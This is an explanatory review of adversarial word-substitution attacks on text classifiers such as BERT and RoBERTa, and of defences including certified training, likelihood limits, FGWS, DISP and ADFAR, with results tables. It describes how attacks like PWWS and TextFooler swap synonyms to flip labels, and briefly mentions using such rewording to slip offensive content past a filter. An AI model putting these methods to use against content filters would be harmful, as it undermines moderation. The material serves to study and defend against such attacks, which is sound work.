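Lu and colleagues tested more directly how n-gram frequency affects classification. They used randomly chosen substitutions to make two versions of each text in the IMDb test set, one with a lower n-gram frequency and one with a higher frequency. They then compared the CNN's confidence in the correct label across the original, lower-frequency and higher-frequency texts.

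The CNN was about as confident on the higher-frequency versions as on the originals, but less confident on the lower-frequency ones. This held for single words and for sequences of two, three and four words. Lu and colleagues chart the confidence scores but do not give averages, so the size of the effect is hard to state.

The test is useful because it uses random substitutions rather than ones selected to do damage. Misleading weights should largely cancel out on average, so the CNN probably loses confidence mostly because words it has learned to use are missing.

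But the two kinds of substitution also tend to remove different words. Lowering the frequency usually means replacing a fairly common word, and raising it means replacing a fairly rare one. If the CNN made little use of the rare words, replacing them would do no harm, whatever took their place. A fairer comparison would replace the same word in the same text twice, once with a rarer synonym and once with a more common one.

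### Errors close to the training data

Many of a classifier's errors lie far from its training data, but some lie near it. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the BERT classifier was tested on untouched IMDb reviews from the same source as its training set. It got 94.1% of them right, so it mislabelled about 6 in every 100.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied both kinds of error with images. One of their datasets consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, rotates, stretches and slants at random. Because they knew the program's rules, they could check whether it was able to produce a given image. They call the set of all images it can produce a manifold.

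They began with a standard attack that changes pixels slightly until the classifier makes a mistake. For each attacked image, they searched for the closest image that the program could have produced with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image straight out of the natural range instead of along it. A word-substitution attack does much the same when it produces a phrase that nobody would write.

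Then they restricted the attacker to the program's own settings, such as rotation and scale, so that every altered image was still one the program could produce. These attacks were much harder to carry out, but they also worked.

Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As more training images lowered ordinary test error, attacks within the natural range also succeeded less often, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. Errors within the range therefore behave like ordinary mistakes, except that an attacker finds them by searching instead of by luck. Training on these errors also reduced the classifier's ordinary test error, especially when there were few training images.

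For text, this suggests that a defence based on word frequencies can at best remove the errors that come from unusual wording. The other errors depend on how good the classifier is, and attackers can search for them using only common words. A low error rate gives limited protection against such a search. If an attacker could try 20 unrelated reviews, each with a 6% chance of being mislabelled, the chance of at least one mistake would be 71%. The real figure should be lower, because variants of a single review are much more alike than unrelated reviews.

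The comparison with images is loose because any change to a word is visible, unlike a tiny change to a pixel, and because no one has a complete set of rules for producing film reviews. The image experiments still show that a classifier can have both kinds of error at once, and that reducing one may not affect the other.

### Rare words or changed meaning?

The errors on rare wording may instead occur because the substitute has a different meaning. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions* gives the example of "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which RoBERTa labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. After PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous", RoBERTa labelled the text negative with 56.3% confidence. WordNet lists these words as synonyms because a smart remark can be impertinent and a sweet smell is an odour. A human reader might well label the altered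 text negative too.

Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they studied changed the text's meaning. They also found that training BERT on similar substitutions cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90% to 30%. This result fits both explanations, because BERT may have learned what the rare words mean or learned to rely less on any single word.

Another possible test is to let attacks use only replacements that are as common as the original word. In preliminary experiments for *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions*, this made the attacks much weaker, but it also left them with fewer candidates. By the earlier calculation, cutting the candidates from ten to three would reduce the attacker's gain from 1.54 to 0.85 standard errors even if frequency had no effect.

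Researchers could separate the explanations by changing how often a classifier sees a word while keeping the word's meaning fixed. They would choose pairs of synonyms that human judges accept as equivalent in particular sentences. They would then train two classifiers on the same reviews, but replace most occurrences of one synonym with the other in one of the training sets. If the classifier that had rarely seen the replaced word made more mistakes on the same test sentences, the low count would have to be the cause.

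Schick and Schütze took texts that BERT classified correctly and hid the most important words one at a time until the predicted label changed. They then replaced the hidden words with random rare synonyms and some misspellings. Each synonym occurred fewer than 100 times in a corpus of Wikipedia articles and books. The synonyms were chosen without using BERT, so they weren't selected to mislead it.

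The researchers then gave BERT better vectors for the rare words without changing the texts. A program called BERTRAM computes each vector from the word's spelling and sentences that contain it. The figures below are for texts with at least one synonym from WordNet. For MNLI, the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For DBpedia, it must identify what kind of thing an encyclopedia entry describes.

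| Task | Accuracy with BERT's own vectors | Accuracy with added BERTRAM vectors | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 53.4% | 62.7% | 20% |
| AG News | 61.9% | 66.6% | 12% |
| DBpedia | 57.6% | 76.7% | 45% |

These are the best of several BERTRAM versions, which also drew on sentences from the unlabelled test texts. Both columns use the same wording, so a change of meaning can't explain the difference between them. Poor vectors therefore seem to cause between an eighth and nearly half of the errors, and possibly more, because BERTRAM's vectors are imperfect too.

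Rare wording probably explains a smaller share of the errors in real attacks than in Schick and Schütze's experiment. They used only synonyms for each word's most frequent sense, which excludes many replacements like "odoriferous" for "sweet". PWWS has no such filter, so more of its successes probably come from changing the text's meaning.

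## Limiting the allowed substitutions to likely language

Synonym lists contain many words, like "odoriferous", that hardly anyone would use in a film review. To make a classifier withstand every replacement on such a list, a defender has to cover those words too, in every combination. Allowing only likely substitutions shortens the list to wording that people might use.

### The permitted set

The permitted set contains every text that an attacker can build by keeping each word or replacing it with a member of its substitution set. Its size is a product:

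number of permitted texts = (1 + substitutes for word 1) × (1 + substitutes for word 2) × …

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight substitutes per word. The median IMDb review had 10³¹ permitted versions, and the review with the most had 10²⁷¹.

A likelihood limit removes words from each substitution set. Even small cuts greatly reduce the number of possible versions of a text, because the numbers of options for each word are multiplied together. A review with 30 replaceable words and five substitutes for each has 6³⁰ versions, or about 2 × 10²³, since each original word can also be kept. With two substitutes for each word, it has 3³⁰ versions, about a billion times fewer.

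### A hard limit and a soft bias

The table lists five candidate replacements for "bad" in the phrase "a bad film", with invented counts of how often the phrase occurs with each word in a corpus. The original phrase occurs 400 times. The score is the natural logarithm of the count plus 0.5.

A hard limit rejects a replacement if the score falls by more than a chosen tolerance. A soft bias keeps all the candidates but picks the common ones more often:

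chance of picking a word ∝ (count + 0.5)^exponent

| Replacement | Invented count | Change in score | Chance with exponent 0 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 900 | +0.8 | 20% | 59% | 82% |
| terrible | 150 | −1.0 | 20% | 24% | 14% |
| poor | 40 | −2.3 | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| wicked | 3 | −4.7 | 20% | 4% | 0.3% |
| deleterious | 0 | −6.7 | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |

A tolerance of 1 allows only "good" and "terrible". A tolerance of 3 adds "poor", 5 adds "wicked", and 7 allows all five. With the soft bias, frequency has no effect when the exponent is 0, and higher exponents make the most common word more likely to be chosen. A negative exponent would favour rare words.

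The soft bias suits a defender who generates training examples at random, because it avoids a sharp cut-off between words with similar counts. But it never rules a word out completely. Even with an exponent of 1, "deleterious" comes up about once in 2,200 draws. A guarantee has to cover a precisely defined set of texts, so it needs a hard limit.

Both rules favour "good", the one candidate that reverses the meaning. Word counts don't show this reversal, so the defender has to filter the candidates by meaning before applying either rule.

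### From a ranking to a fixed limit

Alzantot and colleagues built a likelihood filter into their Genetic attack to make the altered texts read more naturally. The attack looks up to eight neighbours of a word among counter-fitted vectors, tries each one in the sentence, and keeps the four that a language model scores highest. Of the five candidates above, it would drop "deleterious" and keep "wicked". Because the filter ranks candidates without setting a minimum likelihood, it keeps all the neighbours of a word that has only four, however odd they are.

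The attack scores each replacement in the text as altered so far. Jia and colleagues point out that one change can therefore allow or forbid others, which makes it hard to predict which texts the attack can reach. The attack can also replace the same word several times and drift away from the original meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its near-synonyms, then to their near-synonyms and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

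Jia and colleagues therefore allowed only one replacement per word and compared each replacement with the original text:

log P(passage with the replacement) ≥ log P(original passage) − 5

P is the probability that a language model gives to a passage containing the word and up to six words on either side. If the logarithms are natural, a replacement can make the passage almost 150 times less probable and still be allowed.

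This limit is loose. One altered review in the paper calls a film "truly really wicked" where the original had "really really bad". The limit also applies to each word separately, so several replacements can each go as far as it allows, with no check on the combined result. Another altered review contains "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

### Why a smaller set is easier to certify

Certifying a text means proving that the classifier gives the right answer for every permitted version of it. Suppose the simple classifier that adds up one weight per word has weights of −1.5 for "bad", −1.8 for "terrible", −1.2 for "poor", −0.1 for "wicked" and +0.4 for "deleterious", and a meaning filter has already ruled out "good" as a substitute. A negative review uses "bad" three times, and its other words add up to +0.5, so its total is −4. The worst case is the highest total that an attacker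 can reach.

| Tolerance | Highest weight available | Worst total | Certified as negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.2 | −3.1 | Yes |
| 5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | No |
| 7 | +0.4 | +1.7 | No |

The classifier is the same in all three rows, and it still mislabels the review if an attacker writes "deleterious" three times. The stricter limit only excludes that text from the permitted set. A certified accuracy therefore means little without a description of the set, and two certified accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same set.

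Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation for neural networks. For each number in a word's vector, the method finds the lowest and highest values among the original word and its substitutes. It then uses those ranges to calculate the lowest and highest values each layer of the network could produce. If the correct category still scores highest in the worst case, the method certifies the text.

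The calculated ranges are wider than necessary because they include combinations of numbers that don't belong to any actual word, and the excess can grow with every layer. A smaller substitution set gives narrower ranges at the start. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges become too wide to be useful with BERT, which has many layers. The paper proposes a different method that certifies 76.45% of IMDb reviews.

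Jia and colleagues also used the ranges for training, by minimising a mixture of two errors:

training loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst-case loss

The weight κ rose to 0.8 for the CNN on IMDb. Training began with the ranges shrunk to the original word and gradually widened them. Using the full ranges from the start lowered the CNN's certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which suggests that smaller sets make both training and certification easier.

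| Training of the CNN | Accuracy under the Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered examples added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With the worst-case bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The attack may miss some harmful combinations, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. The certified accuracy is a lower limit. For the CNN trained with the bound, the true robust accuracy on the 1,000 reviews tested is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certifying these reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. Training with the bound lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%.

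Jia and colleagues applied the likelihood limit only during testing, which made the test easier. In training, they covered all the neighbours of each word so that the classifier wouldn't specialise in the substitutions that one language model rated as likely.

Training with a strict likelihood limit could also have led the classifier to rely more on words that the attacker can't replace. The classifier benefits from relying on such words, and the limit would create more of them because some words would lose all their substitutes. Jia and colleagues noticed this problem with words that have no counter-fitted vector, and deleted those words from the reviews before training.

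### Certification papers from 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) and *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) do not limit substitutions by likelihood. Both allow each word to be replaced by any of up to eight neighbours within a fixed distance, in every combination. Both papers describe the word vectors as GloVe, a widely used set, and cite Jia and colleagues for the settings. If the vectors were not counter-fitted, some of the neighbours would probably be antonyms.

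The 2025 method calculates how strongly each output of the network can react to each number in its input, and penalises strong reactions during training. It collects these maximum rates in a table called a growth bound matrix, M, which limits the effect of a substitution:

change in output i ≤ sum over all inputs j of Mᵢⱼ × |change in input j|

The correct category's score can fall while a rival's rises, so the label is certain to stay the same only if the correct category leads each rival by more than the sum of their two limits. The 2026 method also limits how quickly the rates change. This second limit matters more when a replacement's vector is far from the original's.

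Both methods can provide guarantees in principle, but the main figures that the papers call certified are accuracies under an attack. Bouri and Saoud claim 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDb, but their results table gives this number as the accuracy under the particle swarm attack. One of the two classifiers with that score, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, was only 76.8% accurate under PWWS, so 84.3% cannot be a guarantee if the permitted set includes the PWWS texts. The results are still good for an attack test, since the same classifier with ordinary training was only 0.3% accurate under the particle swarm attack and 0.2% under PWWS.

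Bouri and colleagues claim 90.7% accuracy under the particle swarm attack for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers, a task of sorting questions into ten topics. That figure counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Clean accuracy was 63.3%, so the classifier labelled about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The paper lists the 2025 method at 67.3%, a figure copied from the 2025 results, which appear to count all test texts. If so, the newer method was about 10 percentage points worse on this test, not 23 points better.

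### How many substitutions keep the meaning

A set of permitted substitutions tests a classifier fairly only if the altered texts still deserve their original labels. Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge the sentiment of 100 reviews altered by successful attacks, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment.

In a stricter test, Hauser and colleagues showed crowdworkers a short passage before and after a single substitution, with the changed word highlighted, and asked how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. The scale ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 5 for "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues collected ratings for 100 substitutions per attack.

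| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Estimated share of attacks that keep the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | Slightly less than TextFooler |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | Below 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | About 1% |

The last column is the basis for their estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks change the meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid:

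share of valid attacks ≈ sum over i of (share of attacks with i substitutions) × qⁱ

Here q is the share of valid substitutions. For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, one with two has 6%, and one with three has 1.4%.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the substitutions in a text are independent of each other. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue, because each substitution affects the next. They argue that the estimate still overstates the share of attacks that preserve the meaning, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. But the estimate could also be too low, because some sentences may be easy to reword throughout, and good substitutions would then occur together. At the extreme, if the substitutions in each text were either all good or all bad, the share for TextFooler would be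 close to 24%. The conclusion that most of these attacks change the meaning is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The two studies' findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Replacing "terrible acting" with "horrific acting" changes the meaning a little but not the sentiment. The question Alzantot and colleagues asked is more relevant to testing a sentiment classifier, although Hauser and colleagues suspect that judges who see long texts overlook details.

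Stricter similarity limits are one response. According to Hauser and colleagues, Morris and colleagues (2020) looked for the similarity at which people agree, on average, that a change preserves the meaning, and arrived at 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. TextFooler requires only 0.5 for words and about 0.88 for sentences. Hauser and colleagues object that the stricter limits also exclude many substitutions that people accepted.

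These checks are still needed with a likelihood limit. BAE chooses words that fit the context, yet it received the lowest ratings for meaning. The attack examples from Jia and colleagues show the same problem with a likelihood limit in place. In a review that complained about some of the "worst writing and directing of the entire year", the attack changed "worst" to "toughest", a common word that fits the sentence but no longer clearly expresses a complaint. In another review, it changed "found" to "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than", which kept the meaning but still flipped the label to positive. The second example reveals a real fault in the classifier, and no reasonable likelihood limit would exclude it.

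In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) tested whether altered texts look suspicious. Crowdworkers rated short film reviews from 1, "very confident" that a human wrote the text without computer alteration, to 5, "very confident" that a computer had altered it. Original texts averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. The Genetic attack, run with a newer language model as its filter, scored 2.23, while TextFooler, which has no such filter, scored 2.24. BAE scored 2.68, higher than an attack that uses misspellings.

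The filter therefore made no visible difference compared with TextFooler, and words suggested by a language model raised more suspicion than words from a synonym list. But judging these texts is difficult, and the raters often disagreed. Tonni and colleagues also cite an earlier survey by Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in which readers suspected 46.5% of the Genetic attack's texts, 50.6% of BAE's and 61.5% of TextFooler's. The Genetic attack's texts raised the least suspicion in both studies, which is weak evidence that the filter helps.

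### Attackers who don't need likely wording

The main objection to a likelihood limit is that real attackers don't have to keep to it. Chen and colleagues (2022), whose argument Tonni and colleagues summarise, give the example of someone trying to get offensive content past a filter. The message only has to remain offensive, however strange the wording. Tonni and colleagues reply that fake reviews and phishing emails also have to convince human readers. This is true, but crowdworkers in their own study rated 64% of the altered texts as probably or certainly human, which suggests that readers are easy to convince.

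The objection is strongest against security claims. Bouri and Saoud note that most certified defences assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, an assumption they call unrealistic. A likelihood limit adds the assumption that the attacker writes fluently. A certified accuracy of 74% guarantees nothing against an attacker who breaks either assumption, for example by using a synonym missing from the list or a very rare one.

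The limit is easier to justify in a test. Someone comparing two classifiers may reasonably ignore failures on "how the am it", because such texts will hardly ever occur unless someone is attacking the system. The test then measures how well each classifier handles plausible rewording. For a spam filter, it makes sense to report results with and without the limit.

The limit is harder to enforce on incoming text because it compares a replacement with the original word, and a filter receives only the altered text. The filter could instead reject any text whose wording is too improbable in absolute terms, but this would also block honest people who use specialist terms or make grammatical mistakes.

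A filter could also apply the comparison in reverse, by checking whether the classifier gives the same answer for more likely versions of the text it receives. In the invented example, a tolerance of 3 forbids changing "bad" to "wicked" but allows changing "wicked" to "bad", because that raises the score. If the filter receives "a wicked film" and has "bad" on its list of synonyms for "wicked", it can therefore test the original text, "a bad film". A change in the classifier's answer is a warning sign of an attack.

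Some unaltered texts would set off the same warning. The robust CNN trained by Jia and colleagues labelled 81% of reviews correctly but was certified on only 74%, so roughly one in twelve correctly labelled reviews was not certified. Checking all the likely versions of a text also takes more work than picking one and classifying it.

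## Replacing rare words in incoming text with common synonyms

If checking every likely version of a text is impractical, a filter can check just one. Frequency-guided rewriting checks the version with common synonyms in place of the rare words, so "odoriferous" becomes "sweet" again. The defender doesn't need to know the original text, but the method works only if the original words, or others that mean much the same, are among the more common synonyms of the attacker's words.

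### FGWS step by step

The method known as FGWS takes its name from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*. It handles each incoming text in five steps:

1. Look up every word in a frequency table built from the classifier's training set, and select the words below a frequency threshold.
2. For each selected word, collect its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours among GloVe word vectors. The experiments used six neighbours for IMDb and eight for SST-2, to match the average number of WordNet synonyms per word.
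3. Take the candidate with the highest count. If it is more frequent than the selected word, put it in the text. Otherwise keep the word.
4. Classify both the incoming text and the rewritten one.
5. Flag the text as attacked if the classifier's confidence in its first answer has fallen by more than a second threshold.

The last step compares two scores for the same category:

fall in confidence = score of the first answer for the incoming text − score of that answer for the rewritten text

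In one example, PWWS changed "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous" in a review of a romantic comedy. FGWS receives only the altered review, which RoBERTa initially classifies as "negative" with a score of 56.3%. FGWS selects both new words and replaces them with their most frequent candidates, "smart" and "sweet". This restores the original review, and the score for "negative" falls by 56.2 percentage points to 0.1%.

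This is a favourable example, because PWWS takes its words from WordNet and FGWS also searches WordNet. If "smart" and "impertinent" share a synonym set, either word can be found from the other. But FGWS can restore the correct label without finding the original word. The Genetic attack changed "first good then bothersome" to "first good then galling", which RoBERTa labelled positive. FGWS replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the label returned to negative.

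FGWS can restore a classifier's original label without undoing every substitution. In the IMDb review where PWWS inserted "stop it out" and "undecomposed fun", FGWS restored "good fun" but left "stop" in place. It also changed "stoop", which PWWS hadn't changed, to "sit". RoBERTa still went back to labelling the review positive, with 88.9% confidence.

### What the two thresholds control

The frequency threshold controls how much of the text FGWS rewrites. If it is too low, many of the attacker's words stay in the text, and if it is too high, FGWS replaces ordinary words as well. To tune it, the researchers tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the frequencies of replaceable words in the training set. They attacked a validation set with the prioritised baseline and compared how well FGWS detected the attacks at each threshold. Tuning therefore needs some attacked texts, but any defender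 can produce them with a simple attack.

The confidence threshold controls how easily FGWS flags a text as an attack. The researchers set it so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of the untouched validation texts. On the test texts, the false-positive rate was 9.3% for IMDb and 11.4% for SST-2. With stricter limits of 1% and 5%, FGWS detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the limit and the attack.

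Rewriting a text can raise an alarm without changing its label, or the reverse. Suppose the alarm threshold is a 30-point drop in confidence. If confidence in "positive" falls from 98% to 60%, the text is flagged but keeps its label. A fall from 52% to 48% changes the label without raising an alarm. A defender can block flagged texts, or ignore the alarms and use the rewritten text's label, in which case only the frequency threshold matters.

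Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes. With two categories, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label is then often just over 50%, so even a perfect repair can lower it by only about 50 points. The threshold for the drop in confidence has to be well below 50 points.

### DISP, a learned alternative

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DISP, which finds and replaces altered words without using word frequencies. DISP uses two BERT models. The first classifies each word as altered or unaltered, and is trained on texts attacked with misspellings and word substitutions. The second hides each word flagged as altered and predicts a vector for it from two words on either side. DISP then replaces the flagged word with the word whose vector is closest to the prediction.

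In one of their tests, the attacker replaced a word in each SST-2 text with one of its ten nearest neighbours among word vectors. This cut BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 65.6%, and DISP raised it to 77.8%. When the researchers restored the original word wherever DISP flagged an alteration, accuracy rose to 79.2%. Poor replacements therefore account for 1.4 points of the lost accuracy, and the remaining 13 points must come from altered words that DISP failed to detect.

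FGWS avoids part of this problem by replacing rare words whether or not anyone has altered them. In the romantic-comedy example, DISP replaced "a impertinent" with "the little" but left "odoriferous" unchanged. RoBERTa's label went back to positive, but with only 79.3% confidence.

DISP also defends against misspellings, while FGWS is suited only to word-level attacks. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also notes this limit of FGWS, which it still uses as a baseline.

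### Results against RoBERTa

The next table compares DISP and FGWS on the same attacked texts. RoBERTa's clean accuracy was 93.4% on IMDb and 94.9% on SST-2. DISP and FGWS had almost equal false-positive rates, at 9.4% and 9.3% on IMDb, and 11.9% and 11.4% on SST-2.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy after attack | After DISP | After FGWS | Attacks detected by DISP | Attacks detected by FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
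| IMDb | Random | 87.3% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 63.6% | 83.5% |
| IMDb | Prioritised | 41.5% | 81.0% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 92.0% |
| IMDb | Genetic | 47.7% | 74.1% | 80.6% | 70.4% | 81.5% |
| IMDb | PWWS | 41.0% | 68.7% | 75.4% | 66.2% | 76.4% |
| SST-2 | Random | 87.2% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 61.3% |
| SST-2 | Prioritised | 68.9% | 80.8% | 84.8% | 69.1% | 74.7% |
| SST-2 | Genetic | 40.8% | 60.1% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
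| SST-2 | PWWS | 57.4% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 59.6% | 65.6% |

On IMDb, FGWS raised accuracy after PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%, recovering about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. It did better than DISP on every IMDb measure in the table. Its advantage in F1 was about 7 points against PWWS and the Genetic attack. The advantage of up to 13.0 points cited in the abstract comes from the random baseline, which fooled RoBERTa on only about 120 of the 2,000 reviews.

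The SST-2 results are weaker. After the Genetic attack, FGWS recovered only about 39% of the lost accuracy, and it detected no more attacks than DISP. SST-2 texts average 19 words, compared with 262 for IMDb reviews, so a single unrepaired word matters more. The replacements that RoBERTa had seen in training on SST-2 were also not much rarer than the original words, which makes it hard to find a frequency threshold that separates the two. The Genetic attack's settings may also have contributed. The attack performed poorly on SST-2 at first, so the researchers let it use words up to twice as far from the original as on IMDb, which made FGWS less likely to restore the original words.

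Rewriting clean text did little harm to accuracy overall. When the researchers rewrote every unattacked test text, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2. The LSTM's rose by 1.0 on IMDb and fell by 2.9 on SST-2, and the CNN's stayed the same on IMDb and fell by 1.8 on SST-2. These are net changes, so newly correct predictions may offset some of the new mistakes.

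All these attacks targeted the classifier without FGWS or DISP in front of it, so the table shows how much each method can undo an attack that didn't account for it. An attacker who knew about the defense would probably do more damage. FGWS is also less effective against some later attacks. Zhu and colleagues measured an AUC of about 70.9% for FGWS against BAE, where guessing scores 50%.

### Replacing words without looking at frequency

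To find out whether frequency matters, the researchers compared FGWS with an unguided method that replaces only words that never occur in the training set, swapping each for a random related word that does. They compared the two on the CNN and the LSTM, but not on RoBERTa. The table shows accuracy under PWWS.

| Classifier and texts | No rewriting | Unguided replacement | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
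| CNN, IMDb | 10.2% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| LSTM, IMDb | 1.6% | 17.3% | 57.1% |
| CNN, SST-2 | 28.1% | 47.4% | 58.1% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 28.6% | 49.7% | 67.2% |

FGWS restored more accuracy than the unguided method in every comparison, including those with the other three attacks. The unguided method was sometimes better at detection. Against random synonyms on SST-2, its F1 was 0.71 with the CNN and 0.69 with the LSTM, compared with 0.69 and 0.62 for FGWS.

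However, the two methods differ both in which words they replace and in what they replace them with. Judging by the average frequencies, only about a tenth of the words that PWWS inserted on IMDb were missing from the training set, so the unguided method left most of the attack in place. The large gap on IMDb shows that it helps to replace rare words as well as unknown ones. It is much weaker evidence on whether the most frequent synonym is a better choice than a random one. Testing this would require replacing the same words in both cases.

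### ADFAR rewrites only suspicious texts

FGWS rewrites every text and then checks whether it was attacked. ADFAR, the method Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) present in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, first runs a detector on the whole text. If the detector detects no attack, ADFAR keeps the classifier's answer. Otherwise, it replaces some of the words at random and uses the classifier's answer for the new version.

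The detector is a second output on the same BERT model that classifies the text, so it adds hardly any computation. Bao and colleagues trained both outputs together on the sum of their errors. They used TextFooler to attack the training texts and taught the detector to tell the attacked texts from the originals. They also trained the classifier on randomly rewritten versions of both the attacked and original texts, so that it could handle rewritten texts later.

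The rewriting works as follows:

- A word counts as rare if its count in a general frequency list is below 200. This applies to about 5,500 of the 50,000 words on the list.
- ADFAR selects 30% of the words in a text, or six words in a 20-word review. It takes the rare words first and makes up the number with random others, but leaves function words unchanged. During training, the share was 25%.
- For each selected word, it finds the 20 most similar words among counter-fitted vectors and keeps the 10 most frequent.
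- It picks one of these at random.

The rewritten text can be ungrammatical. One review in the paper begins "A small essence of a film that challenge ranking" after rewriting. These errors matter little as long as the rewritten text is used only as input to the classifier.

The paper is inconsistent about the last step. The text describes a random choice from the frequent synonyms, but the printed algorithm builds the list of 10 and then draws from all 20. This is probably a misprint, because Bao and colleagues report that favouring frequent synonyms improved accuracy, which couldn't happen if the program ignored the shorter list. Anyone reproducing the results may still want to check which list the published code uses.

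Random choice makes the attacker's search harder because it adds noise to the scores that guide TextFooler. FGWS, by contrast, always rewrites a given text the same way.

The next table shows BERT's accuracy on clean text, followed by its accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent and averaged over five runs. MR is a collection of one-sentence film reviews. SAFER (Ye et al., 2020) averages the classifier's answers over several randomly reworded versions of a text.

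| Texts | No defence | Training on attacked texts | DISP | SAFER | ADFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.2 / 16.9 | 85.6 / 34.6 | 82.0 / 42.2 | 79.0 / 55.4 | 86.6 / 66.0 |
| SST-2 | 93.1 / 39.8 | 92.6 / 48.8 | 91.6 / 70.4 | 91.3 / 75.6 | 92.4 / 75.6 |
| IMDb | 92.4 / 12.4 | 92.2 / 34.2 | 91.7 / 82.0 | 91.3 / 88.1 | 92.8 / 89.2 |
| MNLI | 84.0 / 11.3 | 82.3 / 33.4 | 76.3 / 35.1 | 82.1 / 54.7 | 82.6 / 67.8 |

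ADFAR's clean accuracy was close to unprotected BERT's, except on MNLI, where it was 1.4 points lower. Under attack, ADFAR was clearly more accurate than SAFER on MR and MNLI, and about equal on SST-2 and IMDb. Other tables in the paper list ADFAR's accuracy under attack on SST-2 as 73.8% instead of 75.6%, which would put it slightly behind SAFER. ADFAR took 18.1 milliseconds per MR review, which was faster than SAFER (27.6) and DISP (38.9) but slower than BERT alone (15.7).

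Bao and colleagues then added the parts of ADFAR one at a time. On MR, training on attacked texts gave 34.6% robust accuracy, and rewriting every text raised it to 72.8%. Adding the detector lowered robust accuracy to 66.0% but raised clean accuracy from 85.0% to 86.6%. On SST-2, the detector lowered robust accuracy by 8.8 points and raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Rewriting therefore provides most of the protection, and the detector weakens that protection because the attacked texts it misses reach the classifier unchanged.

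In a test with 500 attacked and 500 untouched texts from each collection, the detector found 84% of the attacked texts on MR and 90% on SST-2. Its precision was 90.1% and 88.0%, so it wrongly flagged about 9% and 12% of the untouched texts. These false-positive rates are similar to those of FGWS, but a false alarm from ADFAR only leads to a second classification, which often gives the same answer.

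Bao and colleagues trained the detector on TextFooler's attacks, but ADFAR also worked against the two other attacks they tested. On MR, it raised robust accuracy from 34.2% to 74.2% under PWWS and from 21.3% to 70.4% under the Genetic attack. Like TextFooler, however, both attacks choose from fixed lists of similar words, so these results don't show how well the detector would handle words suggested by a language model.

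ADFAR also provides a better test of frequency than the unguided method did. Using BERT with ordinary training, Bao and colleagues ran the random rewriting with and without a preference for replacing rare words, and separately with and without a preference for frequent synonyms. Each preference raised both clean and robust accuracy. The paper presents these results only as charts, but they suggest that which words a defender replaces and how common the new ones are both matter.

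### One code for each group of synonyms

The Synonym Encoding Method, from *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, replaces common words as well as rare ones. It sorts the vocabulary into groups of synonyms and gives each group one code, which is a word from the group. The classifier receives only codes, in training and in use. If "film" and "movie" have the same code, an attacker who swaps them does not change the classifier's input.

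To build the groups, the method goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least frequent. For each word that has no code yet, it finds up to ten neighbours within a fixed distance among counter-fitted vectors. The word takes the code of the closest neighbour that has one, or becomes a new code if none do. The method then gives the word's code to all neighbours that don't have one.

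Suppose "movie" comes first and has "film" and "picture" as neighbours. All three get the code "movie". Later the method reaches "photo", whose closest neighbour with a code is "picture". "Photo" therefore becomes "movie", although the two words aren't neighbours. Word counts affect only the order in which the method processes words. This order ensures that each code is the most frequent word in its group, because every more frequent word already has a code when a new one is created.

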